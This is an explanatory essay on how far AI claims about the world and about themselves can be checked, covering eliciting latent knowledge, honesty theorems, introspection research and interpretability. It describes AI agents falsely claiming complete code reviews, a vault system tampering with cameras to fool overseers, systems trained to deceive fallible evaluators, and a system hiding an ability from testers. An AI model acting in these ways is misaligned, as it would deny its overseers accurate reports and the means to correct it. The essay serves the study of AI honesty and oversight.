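Petruzella calls the path a "warrant-conferring pipeline" and argues, among other replies, that nobody has traced it in detail. An AI produces its answers by generalising over its training text in ways that people do not fully understand, so the path cannot be why they trust the answers. Petruzella says instead that "we trust because we can verify, not because we understand the mechanism."

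Claims beyond human expertise strengthen this reply. AlphaZero did not learn its moves from human scholarship, nor did the retinal network learn to recognise a patient's sex that way, yet people trust both because they can look up the results.

Another reply is that nobody can audit how humans arrive at reports of their feelings either. When someone reports a pain, listeners assume that the person has direct access to it, partly because other people's bodies and brains are like their own. Petruzella accepts that AI systems lack this likeness, but asks which other features would count if biology is not all that matters. Petruzella still concedes a real difference, since people can check factual claims in ways that they cannot check claims about experience.

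The pipeline argument covers only some of the claims an AI makes about itself. Petruzella separates reports of uncertainty or limits, reports of preferences, words that suggest feelings ("interesting", "engaging"), and outright claims to conscious experience. The argument is about the last two. People already take reports of uncertainty seriously because they can compare stated confidence with results.

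### An argument that the difference erodes

If people trust an AI's factual claims because they can check them, they don't have that reason to trust claims they can't check. Petruzella does not pursue this. The following argument is a reconstruction that starts from Petruzella's reply.

1. People had better grounds for trusting an AI's claims about the world than its claims about itself because they could check the claims about the world.
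2. Nobody can check some of the claims about the world that AI systems now make.
3. When nobody can check a claim, a listener has only the speaker's competence and honesty to rely on.
4. A listener also has only the speaker's competence and honesty to rely on when the speaker makes a self-claim.
5. For the claims that nobody can check, then, the difference disappears.

Training gives the argument some extra support. Petruzella points out that if developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, to claim that it is, or to express uncertainty, the trained answer becomes suspect. An uncheckable forecast has the same problem. If training rewarded reassuring answers about the economy, a reassuring forecast for 2060 would be weak evidence, and no outcome would come in time to reveal the bias.

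The difference may persist for two reasons. A fact about the world exists apart from the speaker, so people may find another way to learn it. And a certificate or a later outcome can let people check a claim they could not check when it was made. This argument is also a reconstruction, though Evans and colleagues reasoned similarly when they preferred truthfulness to honesty as a public standard.

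The discovery of Neptune, an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), illustrates both objections. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, and astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Anyone with the records and enough mathematics could repeat the calculation, so a sceptic did not have to take their word for it. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. No telescope could have checked a claim about the astronomers' own experience, such as whether they had enjoyed their work.

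The premise that trust depended on checking still holds despite both objections, because establishing the same fact by another method and waiting for an outcome are both ways of checking.

Fewer claims are uncheckable than it seems. Proof-checking kernels checked the Riemann proof that nobody could read, and anyone will be able to check a claim about sea level in 2100 when that year comes, although this does not help an engineer who has to choose the height of a sea wall now. Neither method works for an individual counterfactual, such as whether a patient who had an operation would have died without it, because the outcome without the operation never happened, so no certificate can contain it and there is no other way to learn it.

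When people cannot check an AI's claim about the world, they can still have more to rely on than the AI's competence and honesty. They can put the same question to other systems and other people, though this helps less when the systems share the same mistakes. If an AI claims to have a feeling, by contrast, another model could only guess whether it does. A developer might also be more careful about a forecast today if someone records it and will still hold the developer to it when the outcome is known.

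The weakest premise is that people cannot check an AI's claims about itself. That may be true of claims about feelings, but it is false of "I ran all the tests", because people can compare that report with the agent's log. People can also test what a model says it would do by waiting for it to act or by running it again. The two objections also apply to self-claims, and for some of these the missing check is easier to restore than it is for claims about the world.

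The erosion argument therefore succeeds for a fairly small group of claims, namely individual counterfactuals and forecasts that people must act on long before the outcome. The main advantage these claims still have over a claim about feelings is that people can ask somebody else about them.

### When claims about the speaker are easier to check

One can go further and argue that an AI's claims about itself are now easier to check than its claims about the world. A developer can copy a model, restart it from a saved state and read every number inside it, but nobody can do any of this to an economy. This argument is also a reconstruction, though researchers have published and used its parts.

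The simplest way to check a model's claim about its own behavior is to run the model again. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether, for example, they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then gave the same model that choice in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. They point out that such claims can be verified objectively in this way.

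Rerunning also removes the main obstacle to checking counterfactuals, which is that we usually see only one outcome per case. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says that the applicant's name made no difference. The bank can give a copy of the model the same application with another name and hold everything else fixed, including the random numbers used to pick its words. The bank then sees both outcomes for a single case, which no doctor can do with a patient. If the decision changes, the model's claim about itself is false, and if it doesn't, the test supports the claim only for the name tried.

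Copying the model does not copy its surroundings, though. An agent that spent a day on the internet acted on websites that have since changed, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each character gave hidden weights to five features, such as noise and price. The researchers compared the weights a model reported with the weights its choices implied. Early in training, the weights implied by one model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' weights, but only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

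Atkinson and colleagues then tried to recognise the accurate reporters without reading any reports. In 32 pairs of models, they measured how much the same internal parts mattered for both choosing and reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The result is promising, but the setting is narrow. All the accurate reporters were also built on a late version of one model and all the inaccurate ones on an early version, so the measure might partly reflect the version.

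For most purposes, looking inside a model is still unreliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that translate a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it reads) into plain English. A reader who saw only the translation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Yet for all four published tools tested, the original text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the translation's assertions. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the translation gave several invented names.

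Some of those assertions might describe something the model computed that was not in the text. Lek and colleagues did not test for that. But a translation of this kind is another claim by an AI system, so people have to check it too.

Few people can look inside AI models. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors could generally only send text to unreleased models and read the replies. Even people with full access are far from completely understanding a model. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes GPT-5.6 as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". ARC is trying to explain such networks mechanistically, and the director estimates that it has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

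The reversal argument is right about claims about a model's behaviour, at least for people with access to the model. It is not yet right about claims about beliefs, but it may become so. It offers little for claims about feelings, because a researcher who found an internal pattern that matched every report of enjoyment would still have to decide whether the pattern amounted to enjoyment.

### From "p" to "does the AI believe p?"

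When nobody can check a claim *p*, but the AI making it is known to be competent, an obvious next step is to find out whether the AI believes *p*. This replaces a question about the world with a question about the AI.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this a research problem. Latent knowledge is information a system has that its ordinary output does not reveal. In their example, an AI system operates the many devices that protect a diamond in a vault from thieves. For each possible plan, it predicts what the security camera will show, and it carries out plans whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone.

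To predict the picture from a camera that someone has tampered with, the system must in some sense account for the tampering. The owner would therefore like to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" This is a clear question about the diamond, not about the system's motives. The owner could also add more cameras, since the diamond exists apart from the system. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but do not want to depend on it, because the system would in effect be searching for plans that fool whatever sensors there are.

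They imagine training a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about the vault. People can train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training:

- The direct translator works out what the model knows about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

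The reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs the answer. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about this. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and is fooled by the same trick in 20 of them. A system that predicts the engineer's verdicts can score 1,000, while an honest system that recognises the trick scores 980. In their first theorem, they prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that does as well as possible in training will be dishonest.

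The second theorem applies when the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Both systems then score 1,000, so a training method based only on behaviour provides no basis for preferring the honest one. Given 100 new programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest system rejects them and the other accepts them. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee honesty. They do not show that dishonesty is likely, and a method that used the model's internals or favoured simpler solutions might still find the honest system.

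### Whether there is a belief to find

All this assumes that a language model has beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a modest version of that assumption. The researchers asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict the decisions from a single number inferred from the probability answers, and the reverse.

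This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put their answers in the right order in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, while weaker models were much less predictable. The probability a capable model stated was also a fairly good measure of the inferred number. It is therefore useful to say that such a model believes something, at least in these areas. But its belief could change as it reasoned, so two copies of one model may end up with different beliefs about the same question.

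A human simulator would pass this test too. If it consistently answered as a fooled person would, a single number could summarise all 16 answers, and that number would describe the person's belief about the diamond. The test can show that a model's answers are consistent with one another, but it cannot detect knowledge that doesn't affect any of them.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for some of that hidden knowledge. It checks whether a model's actions help predict the true answer even after accounting for the model's stated probability. If they do, such agents must, in the paper's words, "know more than they say". The test requires the true answers, so it works only on questions that people can already settle.

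### The state of the search in 2025 and 2026

Most experiments use one of two approaches. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will also answer harder ones truthfully. Unsupervised elicitation uses no human answers and searches the model's internals or its judgments for a consistent way of sorting statements into true and false. In 2025 an unsupervised method, internal coherence maximization, matched the performance of training on correct answers for small training sets.

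In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual tests were too easy, so they built harder ones with three features of real problems. In these tests, some other property of the statements stood out more than their truth, nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or some questions had no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of the three kinds of test.

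One test used statements from a fact-checking website, each of which leaned towards one political side. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even when the prompt asked about accuracy. As with consistency checks on forecasts, coherent answers can be false. Combining several methods helped only partly. The models were from the Llama 3.1 family and answered without written reasoning, so current models might do better. But the researchers could measure the failures only because they knew the right answers.

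Other proposals are too new to judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests telling a model during training how good its evaluator is, across a range from poor to excellent, and then, when the model is in use, asking it for the verdict of an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator graded its answers during training, so the method relies on the model extrapolating correctly from the evaluators that did. ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 report.

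The simplest way to learn what a model believes would be to ask it, but this works only if the model can introspect. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines introspection as getting information about one's own internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort. Binder and colleagues found some evidence of such an advantage in 2024, though only on simple tasks. A Llama model predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than a GPT-4o model trained on those answers. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are sceptical of later claims that models can detect when researchers tamper with their activations. The three models they tested could not reliably distinguish such tampering from an odd prompt, and they argue that behaviour alone can never establish introspection in a strong sense. *Who Put the I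 in AI?* (2026) proposes counting a self-report as evidence if, among other things, it changes when someone changes the state it describes. Human reports meet that standard, since people under anaesthesia give none and notice the gap when they wake.

### Why a sincere AI can still be wrong

If researchers could always read off what a system believes, they would know whether it was honest, but an honest answer can still be false. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A system that gives *p* a probability of 60 percent is therefore honest when it asserts *p*, and if its probabilities are well calibrated, about 40 percent of the claims it asserts with that probability will be false.

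They also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for systems above some level of ability, but only in suitable environments and only if the system is in a position to guess correctly. Greater ability cannot help where the evidence does not determine the answer. A weather-monitoring system whose wind gauge has jammed can infer something from the temperature and rain, but it may not be able to recover the wind speed. Forecasts for 2060 and many counterfactuals probably have the same problem.

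How much a perfect test of honesty would help depends on whether more of a system's errors come from dishonesty or from honest mistakes. Suppose a system's honest answers to some kind of question are right 80 percent of the time and its dishonest ones 50 percent. If 90 percent of its answers are honest, it is right 77 percent of the time overall, and discarding the dishonest answers would raise this only to 80 percent. If only half are honest, the test would raise accuracy from 65 to 80 percent. The test would not help the government whose two AI advisers have equal records and opposite forecasts, because both advisers may be honest.

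Sincere claims about oneself can be false too. Petruzella cites people with depersonalisation disorder, who say they feel like automatons without a real inner life, although they plainly still have experiences. So neither an AI's sincere denial that it has feelings nor a sincere claim to have them would settle whether it does.

### "I checked this and found no error"

The claim "I checked this and found no error" is partly about the AI system itself, since it means that the system ran a check that found nothing. Most listeners also take it to mean that there is no error, which is a claim about the world. The statement is useful only if the check would probably have caught any error, which is a claim about the system's ability.

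The part of the claim about the AI itself is often the easiest to confirm, using the log and tests with planted errors. No one may be able to check whether this particular file is free of errors.

Suppose that one file in ten has a defect and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. At the 32 percent miss rate that Smyth and colleagues found for agents that had opened every file, a clean report lowers the chance that a file has a defect from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent. At the 58 percent rate for agents that falsely claimed a complete review, it lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. Catching false claims of a complete review is therefore useful, but even when the claim is true, the agent may have missed a defect, and no log will show that.

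People can test whether claims like "I am 90 percent sure that this theorem is true" are calibrated, but the number may still misstate the system's own uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research by Miao and Ungar, among others, in which signs of uncertainty in a model's activations did not appear in the confidence it wrote. Smolin and Wilder's more favourable result doesn't contradict this, because they inferred beliefs only from what models wrote.

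### Claiming too much and claiming too little

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves an asymmetry in claims about discrimination, the ability to tell two inputs apart. Testing can refute a system's false claim that it can tell two inputs apart, but no test of its behaviour is guaranteed to refute a false claim that it can't.

A tester has two X-rays, one of which shows a hairline fracture, and can see the difference between them. The tester shows the system each X-ray and accepts any reply that looks the same to the tester as the X-ray shown. A system that sees no difference has to give both X-rays the same reply, which cannot match both, so it fails at least once. A system that does see the difference can treat the two X-rays as identical. It then behaves exactly like a system that sees no difference, so the tester cannot detect that it sees one.

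The wine expert is in the same position. An expert who falsely claims to taste a difference will soon fail the coin-toss test, but one who can taste it can hide the ability by guessing.

The proof assumes that a system's reply depends only on how it perceives the input, with no memory of earlier tests. (Mahran counts any random numbers as part of the input.) The tester must be able to tell the two inputs apart and must try both. A system can also tell things apart without understanding them. One that copies whatever it receives would pass the X-ray test without knowing what a fracture is. And a system that hides an ability may slip and reveal it. The theorem shows only that a system that never slips leaves no trace of the ability in its behaviour, so the remaining hope is to find the distinction inside the model.

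Honesty does not fully solve the problem. Mahran also proves that a system cannot discover its own blind spots from what it perceives, because it cannot distinguish two X-rays that look identical to it from one X-ray shown twice. An honest system can therefore report that it found no error when there are errors of a kind it cannot see.

### Eight claims compared

Knowing whether a claim is about the world or about the speaker tells you little about how hard it is to check. It is more useful to ask whether there is a fact that doesn't depend on how the AI describes it, who can find it out, and when. The first four claims below are about the world, and the last four are about the speaker.

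| Claim | Is there an independent fact? | Who can reach it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Riemann hypothesis is true" | Yes | Anyone with a suitable computer and a trusted checker | Now |
| "This program has no exploitable flaw" | Yes, once someone defines "exploitable" | An attacker can refute it, and proofs can rule out some kinds of flaw | A refutation could come at any time, a full confirmation perhaps never |
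| "Average sea level will be at least half a metre higher in 2100 than in 2000" | Not yet | Anyone with the measurements | 2100 |
| "This patient would have died without the operation" | Disputed, since the other outcome never happened | Nobody | Never |
| "I ran all the tests" | Yes, in the log | Anyone with the log | As soon as the work ends |
| "I would choose option B" | Yes, in what the model does | Anyone who can run the same model | Now, and for as long as somebody keeps a copy |
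| "I believe that the diamond is still there" | Probably, as a pattern in the model's behaviour and activations | People with access to the model, in part | Unreliably now, perhaps better later |
| "I enjoy this problem" | Disputed | The model itself, if anyone | Unknown |
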